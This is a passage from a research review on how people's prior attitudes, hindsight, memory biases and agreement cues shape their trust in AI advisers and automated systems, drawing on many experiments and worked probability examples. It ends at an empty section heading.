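Researchers can change what people expect of a particular system, but they cannot easily change someone's general attitude to AI, so they usually measure that attitude and then show everyone the same output. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed 1,072 people a false claim that falling gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest violent crime rate in 50 years, then a correction that supposedly came from an automated fact-checker. Participants with less trust in AI rated the fact-checker as more biased (r = .26) and less reliable (r = .56). The correlations were similar in a separate study of 302 people.

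These figures do not show that distrust made people misjudge the fact-checker. People who distrust AI may differ from others in other ways that affect their ratings. The trust questionnaire asked whether AI was trustworthy and useful for fact-checking, so the later question about reliability partly repeated it. Participants had also seen the system check only one claim, so even a perfect Bayesian's rating would mostly reflect their prior.

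Amaddio and colleagues told a random half of participants that the fact-checker was 67% accurate and the other half that it was 97% accurate. Participants given the higher figure saw the system as less biased, and this effect was larger among those who trusted AI more. The published coefficients imply that the higher figure lowered perceived bias by roughly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for someone one standard deviation above average in trust, and made almost no difference for someone one standard deviation below. Ratings of reliability showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could have been due to chance.

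Sceptics may have doubted the accuracy figure as well as the system. That can be reasonable, since developers have an interest in quoting high figures, but it means publishing better test results may do little to change their minds.

In the larger study, ratings also varied with participants' politics. The correction contradicted a claim that favoured gun control, and people who supported gun control rated the fact-checker as less reliable. The difference was greater when participants had read that the fact-checker was only 67% accurate. The smaller study found no such difference. Amaddio and colleagues point out that the pattern could reflect either partisanship or Bayesian reasoning, since someone who knows a lot about gun control and nothing about the fact-checker can sensibly judge the fact-checker by what they know about gun control.

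Existing attitudes should have most influence when performance is hard to judge. *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) tested this with an automated aid for screening X-ray images. The study measured people's stated willingness to trust machines and their implicit attitudes, which are associations they may not be aware of. Researchers infer these from how quickly people sort words and pictures. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people with more favourable implicit attitudes trusted it more, whatever they said about machines in general. A user who interprets unclear results this way can end up treating their own attitude as evidence about the system.

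A description of an AI can similarly affect how people judge it after an unfavourable decision. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI manager either named a participant as the best player or passed them over. Among those it passed over, people who had read that the AI was highly competent rated it better on fairness, trust and four other qualities. Among those it chose, the description affected only ratings of leadership. The effects were small, explaining about 1% to 2% of the variation in ratings. The description may matter more to people who are passed over because they have to decide whether the manager judged badly or they played badly.

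Low expectations can also lower ratings. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Ragot and colleagues in which people rated AI-generated art less favourably when it was labelled as AI-made than when it was labelled as human-made.

Trust might also carry over from one answer to the next. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to each judge an AI's recommendations for 21 invented patients. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, then learned whether it was correct. When a clinician rated one recommendation a point higher, they tended to rate the next one 0.27 points higher.

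Choudhury and colleagues report only an association between trust in one recommendation and trust in the next. Some people give high ratings to everything, so their consecutive ratings will be similar whatever the AI does. Some carry-over would also be sensible, since the clinicians were learning about the AI as they went.

The clinicians' trust depended on more than their earlier opinions. They trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, by 0.77 points on average, even before they learned which were wrong. They still accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748), so their doubts often did not stop them from relying on the AI.

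### When high expectations backfire

High expectations sometimes seem to make people judge automation more harshly. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues found that people initially expected an automated aid to perform well. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had an explanation for why it might err. Psychologists attribute this reaction to a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines perform almost without fault. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that this belief may explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation.

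Under the counting rule, a user with high expectations can lose more trust after an error than a user with low expectations and still think better of the AI. High expectations fully backfire only if people end up with a lower opinion of the AI than they would have had with lower expectations.

Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants used an automated system that was right 75% of the time, after reading that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those who had read 60% or 75% underestimated the system's reliability, while those who had read 90% gave more accurate estimates. The inflated figure seems to have offset a general tendency to underestimate. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Pop and colleagues changed an aid's reliability partway through a simulated X-ray task. People who expected more of automation responded more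 strongly to the change, but they did not necessarily end up with a lower opinion of the aid.

People's beliefs about what an error means may matter more than how few errors they expect. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that separates high expectations from all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after an aid's errors. High expectations alone did not predict a larger loss.

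A calculation shows why all-or-none thinking could have this effect. Suppose a user believes that every AI is either excellent and right 99% of the time, or useless and right half the time. The user thinks theirs has a 90% chance of being excellent, so they expect 94% of its answers to be right. An error is 50 times as likely from a useless AI as from an excellent one, so a single error lowers the user's estimate of that chance from 90% to 15%. The table compares this user with two who follow the counting rule and whose initial beliefs carry as much weight as ten answers.

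| User | Expected accuracy at the start | After one error | After 100 answers, 80 of them right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts answers, with high expectations | 94% | 85% | 81% |
| Counts answers, with moderate expectations | 75% | 68% | 80% |
| All-or-none thinker | 94% | 57% | 50% |

After one error, the all-or-none thinker has a lower opinion of the AI than the user who expected less from the start. After 100 answers, the all-or-none thinker is almost certain that the AI is useless, even though 80 were right. They update their beliefs correctly at every step, but they never considered that an AI could be good and still make mistakes. This may be why explanations helped in the research by Dzindolet and colleagues, since a user who knows why a good system sometimes fails has less reason to conclude that it is useless.

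Disappointment can also lower ratings directly. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which people saw other players' ratings of a video game before playing it. People who had seen good ratings rated the game more highly if it lived up to them, but more harshly if it was unenjoyable.

High expectations therefore seem most likely to raise ratings when an AI's performance is hard to assess or close to what the user expected. They are more likely to lower ratings when the AI clearly falls short, particularly if the user sees any error as a sign that it doesn't work. The effect may also depend on what people are asked to rate. Barg-Walkow and Rogers asked how reliable a system was, while Michalco and colleagues asked how good a game was, which people can answer by saying whether it disappointed them. If a company oversells an AI, its customers could overestimate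 how often it is right and still be unhappy with it.

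## How do hindsight and memory distort the record?

Users often judge an AI days or weeks after using it. By then they usually know how things turned out, and they rely on memory for what the AI advised, how plausible the advice seemed and which parts of the work it did. Misremembering any of these can change their opinion of the AI, even if they judged each answer fairly at the time.

### Two ways to measure hindsight bias

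*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes the two main experimental designs. In the memory design, people make an estimate, learn the correct answer and then try to recall their estimate. Someone who guessed that a piano has 50 keys, and then learns that it has 88, may recall having guessed 80. In the hypothetical design, people learn the answer first and then state what they would have guessed without it. They might also say 80, although people who don't know the answer guess around 50. Both designs include control questions whose answers participants never learn. This lets researchers separate hindsight bias from ordinary forgetting, which moves recalled estimates in no particular direction.

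Researchers could use either design to study AI advice. Suppose an AI tells a shop owner that the cost of a van is tax-deductible. In the memory design, the owner would estimate how likely the advice was to be right, follow or reject it, learn the tax office's ruling and later try to recall the estimate. In the hypothetical design, a second owner would learn of the advice and the ruling together, then give the estimate they would have made without knowing the ruling. The table uses invented figures to show how hindsight bias could distort the first owner's memory.

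| Owner's decision | AI's advice | Original estimate that the AI was right | Recalled estimate | What the owner may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed it | Wrong | 70% | 50% | The error was foreseeable, so the AI is worse than it seemed |
| Rejected it | Wrong | 40% | 20% | The error was obvious, so the AI is poor |
| Followed it | Right | 70% | 85% | The advice was bound to be right, so the AI is dependable |
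| Rejected it | Right | 40% | 60% | The advice always seemed fairly sound, so there is little to learn |

The hindsight findings below come from studies of quizzes, invented battles, government policy and mock trials, so they are only indirect evidence about people who take advice from AI.

Hindsight can make a hard question look easy, so that an error on it damages trust more than it should. Suppose a good AI would get 40% of hard questions wrong and a mediocre one 60%, while on easy questions the figures are 1% and 10%. A mediocre AI is then 1.5 times as likely as a good one to get a hard question wrong, and 10 times as likely to get an easy one wrong. A user who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is good, and otherwise mediocre, should lower that to 40% after an error on a hard question. If hindsight makes the question look easy, the user will lower it to 9%.

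Successes have a less predictable effect, because hindsight could make an AI look both more reliable and less useful. A user who remembers being confident in a correct answer may feel that their trust was well founded. But if the answer seems inevitable in hindsight, the user may also feel that they already knew it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes a similar problem in intelligence work, where systematic biases lead other people to undervalue what analysts do.

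Users' motives may also affect how they remember events. Bernstein and colleagues describe a theory that people cope with disappointment by deciding that a bad outcome was likely all along. Another theory is that people see a bad outcome as less predictable when it followed from their own decision, because a predictable one would reflect badly on them. The shop owner who followed wrong advice could therefore decide that nobody could have spotted the error, which would protect the AI's reputation as well as the owner's.

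Hindsight bias can reverse when the outcome conflicts with other evidence. In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, participants read about an invented battle and estimated how likely each result would seem to someone who didn't know who had won. Those told that the less disciplined army had won gave that result lower estimates than the control group did. An AI's error might similarly look less foreseeable afterwards if a persuasive explanation came with it.

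According to Bernstein and colleagues, most researchers agree that hindsight bias in the memory design begins when people cannot retrieve their original estimate. They then reconstruct it, and the correct answer influences the reconstruction. This could easily happen to people who use AI every day, because they rarely write down how likely they think an answer is to be right.

### Judging a decision by what became known later

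Hindsight can also make people expect too much of whoever made a decision. In *Information projection*, the economist Kristóf Madarász models evaluators who exaggerate how much of their own information other people share. When they review a decision after learning more about the case, they overestimate what an expert could have known at the time, so they underrate experts on average.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI that predicts which deliveries will be late. Suppose a good system would be right 70% of the time with the information available in advance, and a mediocre one 50%. A manager who reviews the predictions later knows about the storms and strikes that caused the delays, and so assumes that a good system would have been right 95% of the time and a mediocre one 70%. If the system gets seven out of ten predictions right, the evidence favours "good" by about 2.3 to 1, but the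 manager will think it favours "mediocre" by about 25 to 1. Further experience would reinforce the manager's mistake, because a good system's long-run record of 70% is what the manager expects from a mediocre one.

Madarász's model also predicts that experts, to protect their reputations, will be reluctant to base predictions on evidence that complements what evaluators learn later. A doctor might avoid ordering a scan that is ambiguous now but would look clear to anyone who later knew where the tumour was. *Biases of Others*, an unpublished 2014 paper, supports both parts of the argument with an experiment. Better-informed participants exaggerated the extent to which less-informed participants should act as if they had the same information, and the less-informed participants anticipated this.

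Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, tested whether hindsight bias lowers trust. On 15 March 2020, early in the US Covid-19 outbreak, they asked people which restrictions the authorities should impose and how often the federal government could be trusted to do what is right. In mid-April, near the peak of the first wave, 805 respondents took a second survey. They tried to recall their March answers, earning 25 cents for each correct one, and said which restrictions they now thought the government should have imposed in March.

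On a scale from 0 (least restrictive) to 1 (most restrictive), the average answer in March was 0.61. In April, respondents thought that 0.76 would have been right for March, and they recalled having answered 0.70. Their memories had moved more than halfway towards their new opinion. Herz and colleagues measured each person's hindsight bias as

|new opinion − original answer| − |new opinion − recalled answer|

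This measure is zero for someone who remembers perfectly and positive for someone whose recalled answer is closer to their new opinion than their original answer was. Its mean was 0.12.

People with more hindsight bias tended to lose more trust in the government, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.09), and people who were already losing trust may have been more inclined to claim they had known better. To test for a causal effect, the researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents to give their new opinion before trying to recall their old one, which made the old one harder to remember. Their average hindsight bias was 0.145, compared with 0.106 in the other half, and their trust fell by 0.14 standard deviations more.

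From these differences, Herz and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more hindsight bias reduces the change in trust by 0.63 standard deviations. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from a small change: the question order shifted hindsight bias by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to about three times the estimate. The difference in trust between the two halves was statistically significant on one test (p = .047) but not on another (p = .099). The researchers also assumed that question order affected trust only through hindsight bias. They examined several other explanations, including a wish to appear consistent, but none fitted all their results.

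Herz and colleagues predict only that a person with hindsight bias will judge the government more harshly than an otherwise identical person without it, so the biased person's trust need not fall. If an AI performs well, a user with hindsight bias might trust it more over time but still less than its record deserves.

### When the AI supplies the hindsight

An AI can also change how people judge someone else's mistake. In an experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% of jurors found the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it.

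Here the jurors were judging the radiologist, not the AI. The difference also doesn't measure hindsight bias, since jurors in every group knew that the patient had a bleed. And jurors were partly reasonable to be harsher when the AI caught what the radiologist missed, because the AI's finding was evidence that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a warning.

How much that warning should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. When jurors learned the AI's false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false, only 48.8% found the radiologist liable. Jurors see the one alarm that turned out to be correct, but a working radiologist also sees the false ones and has to decide which to dismiss. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people often think of AI as "magic" that gets everything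 right. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong.

When the radiologist read the scan also affected the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which an AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning.

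Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that such judgements discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then have unnecessary follow-up tests. This resembles the defensive behaviour in Madarász's model. It could also affect the AI's reputation, since radiologists who go along with its false alarms for legal reasons will appear to agree with it more often than they do.

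### Errors at the end

Even users who know exactly how well an AI did on each task may misremember its overall performance. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a small table. The robot succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Everyone saw the same videos in one of three orders. Participants rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after each video. After the last one, they played a short memory game and then rated the robot overall.

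| Order of the videos | Average of the six ratings | Overall rating at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures first, successes last | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Successes first, failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The three groups judged the individual videos about equally, but the group that saw the failures last gave a much lower final rating. They also trusted the robot less, at 2.59 out of 7 compared with about 3.7 in the other groups. Luebbers and colleagues call this recency bias, the tendency for the latest events to influence memory most. They found no sign that early failures did lasting damage.

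Recency does not fully explain the results. If people gave more weight to the latest videos, those who saw the successes last should have given the robot an overall rating above the average of their six ratings, and they did not. Late failures seem to have counted heavily but late successes did not seem to count extra, although with about 18 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Some participants may also have thought the robot was getting worse. A lower rating would then be a reasonable forecast but a poor summary of what they had seen.

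Another explanation is the peak-end rule, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In 2023, Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the rule with an automated system for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The system made a run of errors early, in the middle or late in the task, or made no such run, and its average reliability was the same in each case. People trusted it less when the run came late than when there was no run. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the peak-end rule, but comparing late runs with early ones would be a stronger test, because a run of errors might lower trust whenever it happened.

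Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how serious an error was and when it happened. Their 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images for either military security or social media moderation. In most groups the AI made a single mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the mistake was severe and came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

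These figures fit the peak-end rule, since a severe final error is both the most intense moment and the end, but the evidence is limited. Differences between individual groups were statistically reliable only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also cite a study by Rossi and colleagues in which a robot's severe errors damaged trust more at the start of an interaction than at the end.

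A severe error can be a good reason to rely less on an AI where mistakes have serious consequences, much as Brian's missed cancer was a reason for caution. But under the counting rule, the error's position in the sequence should not affect an estimate of the AI's accuracy.

Designers could exploit these effects. Freel and colleagues warn that a system could order its outputs to finish on a success and appear more reliable than it is. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot could soften the impression left by a failure by prolonging the interaction, or make likely failures more prominent when a user trusts it too much. They also recommend that researchers average ratings taken throughout a session, which removed the effect of order in their experiment.

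### Who had the idea?

A user can also lose track of which work the AI did. For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of ideas for solving problems such as ocean plastic waste, and to write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and tried to remember whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with the AI.

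| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants were worst at remembering where an idea came from when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. They identified the source correctly only 37.7% of the time, and usually claimed the idea as their own. They were about 80% confident on average, and hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When they had thought of an idea alone and used the AI to write the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time.

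This confusion could hide a real difference in quality. Suppose a user takes ten ideas from an AI and writes them up alone, and the AI writes up ten of the user's own ideas. Of these, 80% of the AI's ideas and 60% of the user's are good. If the user misattributes ideas at the rates Zindulka and colleagues measured, and does so equally often for good and bad ideas, about 70% of the ideas they attribute to each source will be good.

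Trust could make the errors more one-sided. A user who thinks highly of the AI might credit it with the best ideas, while a sceptic might blame it for the worst. Zindulka and colleagues did not test this, but they found that when participants couldn't remember a source, they tended to claim ideas as their own and attribute sentences to the AI. Many also judged by writing style, which is a poor guide to who had the idea.

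### Blame when the result comes late

When an outcome depends on many steps, users may remember every step and still blame the wrong one. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Over seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. Each minute, one AI recommended how many to send to attack and another recommended how many to use in defence. Players saw running scores but learned the final result only after making all their decisions. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 people.

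The timing of the defence had the most effect on the score. Players did best when they sent out defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence AI tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often switched from attacking early, as the attack AI recommended, to attacking late, though this had less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

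The players' behaviour has other possible explanations. Those who had defended in the way the defence AI favoured often changed their defence after a bad game, so they did not overlook the defence entirely. Holding back an attack also keeps aircraft available for defence, so it may have been an attempt to fix the right problem. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played. After every game they asked players how much they trusted each AI, but they did not analyse the answers, so it is unclear whether players lost trust in the attack AI or just tried something new.

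Misplaced blame could badly distort users' views of AIs that work together. Suppose one AI gathers the figures for a report correctly 90% of the time, and another analyses them correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and a report is sound only when both are right, 54% of reports will be sound. A user who blames the first AI for every bad report will think that it is right 54% of the time and that the second is always right.

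## How do people judge an AI when nobody tells them whether it was right?

Unlike participants in most experiments on changing trust, few people who ask a chatbot for advice soon learn whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. Financial or career advice may take years to show results, and someone whose job application fails can't easily tell whether the AI's suggestions were to blame. Some historical and personal questions never get a settled answer.

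Acting on advice can also prevent people from finding out whether it was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how the applicant would have done.

Users who aren't told whether an AI was right still form opinions of it. They can judge it by whether it agrees with them, how confident it sounds, how fluently it argues or how much it flatters them. Some of these cues are related to accuracy, but less closely than users tend to assume.

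### Five conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answer after each conversation.

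In the first three experiments, the researchers told the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time for some participants, half the time for others and never for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

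| Final question | Saw correct answers? | Assistant always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One they were unsure of (first experiment, 123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure of (second experiment, 128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they were sure of and had right (third experiment, 106 people) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
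| One they were sure of and had right (third experiment, 97 people) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without it, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The 10-point gap in favour of the assistant that was always wrong could easily be chance. Still, the participants who saw that assistant had been 95% confident, on average, in a correct answer, and 48% gave it up to follow an assistant that had been wrong all four times before.

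Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed an assistant after learning that it had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Many were so unsure about the last question that they might have switched anyway, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have done so by chance. Still, anyone who had learned that the assistant was always wrong could have kept their own answer.

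People without feedback noticed some of the errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, they gave in 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated the frequency of mistakes at 4.0 out of 7 for the assistant that was always wrong, compared with 3.0 for the one that was always right. But after resisting a bad argument, they trusted the assistant just as much on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They had some reason to be cautious, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

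An assistant that argues for the wrong answer every time is an extreme case. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in one session, so people with more at stake, or months of experience, might learn more.

### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and that reliance fell mainly when they saw evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved itself. The high initial reliance fits *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which found that people generally expect an AI to outperform humans and need a lot of evidence to change their minds. These expectations matter more when people get no information that could correct them. In a lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*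 (2024), participants who did not know an AI's accuracy were more likely to switch to its answer if they expected it to be accurate.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. The 263 people making decisions talked either to the newer GPT-5 or to another participant, and all got feedback. Their final answer matched the adviser's in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a person. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

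The AI may have argued better, so this result doesn't necessarily show that people trust machines more than each other. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. When defending a correct answer, it made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the humans. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. These participants were no more likely to be persuaded than those who recognised that their adviser was human.

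The third experiment supports the same conclusion. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating an answer. When the first such message contradicted them, roughly 30% of those receiving feedback switched to the assistant's answer, compared with 60% to 75% of those who had a conversation. High initial reliance therefore seems to depend a good deal on the assistant's arguments, and not only on trust people already had.

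Confirmed successes also raise trust in an AI, but trust often starts too high to grow much. In the third experiment, 67% of participants who had seen proof of the assistant's perfect record followed it, compared with 38% of those who had not. In the fourth, an AI with a perfect record persuaded over 90% of participants in the last conversation. One comparison suggests that it would have persuaded about 74% with no record, though the difference was less clear when the researchers used a broader set of first conversations.

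### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

In the first four conversations of these experiments, the assistant agreed with each participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, whether it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants therefore could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them, which is the cue they might otherwise have relied on most.

Outside the laboratory, agreement can be informative. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show how much it reveals about an adviser. Suppose a user gets a share a of two-choice questions right, the adviser gets a share b right, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

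agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. The better adviser agrees more often, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Someone who treats agreement as accuracy will underrate both advisers, and would judge even a perfect adviser to be right only 70% of the time.

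A user who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by turning the formula round:

b = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

With agreement of 62% and a = 0.7, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 0.32/0.4, or 80%. Learning this way is slow because dividing by 0.4 magnifies every chance fluctuation. The user would need about nine times as many answers to estimate the adviser's accuracy as precisely as they could with feedback. If the user is only guessing, a is 0.5 and the formula divides by zero, so agreement provides no information about the adviser's accuracy. The people answering Jones and colleagues' questions were roughly in this position.

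Users can judge advisers better by taking their own confidence into account. Suppose the same user is sure about half of the questions and gets 90% of those right, and guesses at the other half. On the questions they are sure about, they will agree with the better adviser 74% of the time and with the worse one 58% of the time, a gap of 16 points. On the rest, they will agree with each adviser half the time. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this. A person who is 80% sure of an answer should give an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of having been right, rather than count the adviser's answer as an error.

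To test the idea, researchers had people judge which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, hear an adviser's opinion and then revise their judgement. The advisers were photographs with recorded voices, and the researchers controlled what the voices said. The difficulty was adjusted so that people were right about 70% of the time. In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. People relied more on accurate advisers whether or not they got feedback. They also gave accurate advisers higher trust ratings, although without feedback the evidence for this was too weak to rule out chance.

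The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. It had four advisers, including two designed so that the one who agreed with participants more often was less accurate. Participants typically got seven of every ten judgements right, and both of these advisers agreed with about 5.5 of those seven. They differed on the three mistakes. One endorsed an average of 2.5 mistakes, so it agreed with participants 80% of the time and was right 60% of the time. The other endorsed an average of 0.5, so it agreed 60% of the time and was right 80% of the time.

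Without feedback, people's trust ratings rose with how often an adviser agreed with them, but showed no sign of rising with how often the adviser was right. Advisers who agreed more also had more influence on people's final judgements. More accurate advisers had more influence too, though this effect was borderline. People's confidence could explain why accuracy had an effect without feedback. People tend to be more confident when they are right, so a larger share of an accurate adviser's agreements will be with judgements people feel sure of. Even with feedback, people gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them, which Pescetelli and Yeung suggest may be confirmation bias.

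A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, tested the role of confidence directly. Three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. The first agreed more when the participant was confident, the second agreed more when the participant was unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on confidence. With feedback, people trusted the second adviser more than the first, which was sensible because support is most useful to someone who is right but unsure. Without feedback, people rated the first adviser highest. Its lead over the third was reliable but its lead over the second was not, so the evidence that people weight agreement by their own confidence is good but incomplete.

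Judging others by agreement can also divide a group. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a population in which half started out inclined to one answer and half to the other, though both halves were equally accurate on average. When feedback was rare and the evidence weak, individuals came to trust those who shared their inclination more than those who didn't. When they always got feedback, they trusted both halves equally.

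### A model that makes the user's mistakes

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers had human faces and voices. Lu and Yin tested whether people also judge machine-learning models by how often the models agree with them, using models of equal accuracy. Participants read about people who had met at speed-dating events and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose 20 questions on which people in a pilot study tended to be confident and to agree with each other. The majority of pilot participants was right on 14 of these and wrong on six.

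The researchers then set three models' predictions so that each model was right on 14 of the 20 questions. The table shows how each model would look to a user who always gave the majority answer.

| Model | Agrees where the user is right (14 questions) | Agrees where the user is wrong (6 questions) | True accuracy | Accuracy judged by agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 70% | 100% |
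| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 70% | 40% |

Suppose the user counts every agreement with a model as a right answer and every disagreement as a wrong one. The first model makes exactly the user's mistakes, so it appears perfect. The third makes six mistakes, none of them the user's, and appears to be right less than half the time. If the user starts at Beta(8, 2), expecting 80% accuracy, they will end up expecting 93% from the first model and 53% from the third. If the answers were marked correctly, they would expect 73% from either.

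The model that looks worse is more useful if the user looks up the correct answer whenever a model disagrees with them. The high-agreement model never disagrees on a question they got wrong, so they stay at 14 right. The low-agreement model leads them to check 12 questions, including all six they got wrong, so they finish with 20 right. Checking takes work, and a user who can't check gains much less from a model that disagrees with them.

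Lu and Yin's 301 participants largely followed the pattern in the table, but they did not always side with the majority, so actual agreement averaged 90%, 67% and 45%. Those with the high-agreement model thought it more accurate, competent and reliable. All participants then saw identical predictions on ten harder questions. When a prediction differed from their first answer, people who had used the high-agreement model switched to the prediction about half a standard deviation more often than those who had used the low-agreement model. They also followed the model more often on the questions it got wrong.

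In a second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 questions. Their reliance on the model then depended on that figure, and the researchers found no clear effect of how often it had agreed with them earlier. Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those it had agreed with more often still rated it as more competent and reliable, but they didn't follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that someone who disagrees with a model and then learns that it is usually right may start to doubt their own judgement.

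Such self-doubt could also explain the results of a third experiment, which varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with a model. The results supported neither of its two main predictions. Confident disagreements lowered people's reliance on the model only when they had also been confident on the questions where they agreed with it. People who were unsure about most questions thought less of both the model and themselves. To decide whether to follow an AI, users have to compare its accuracy with their own, and without feedback they may misjudge both.

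### Agreement among professionals

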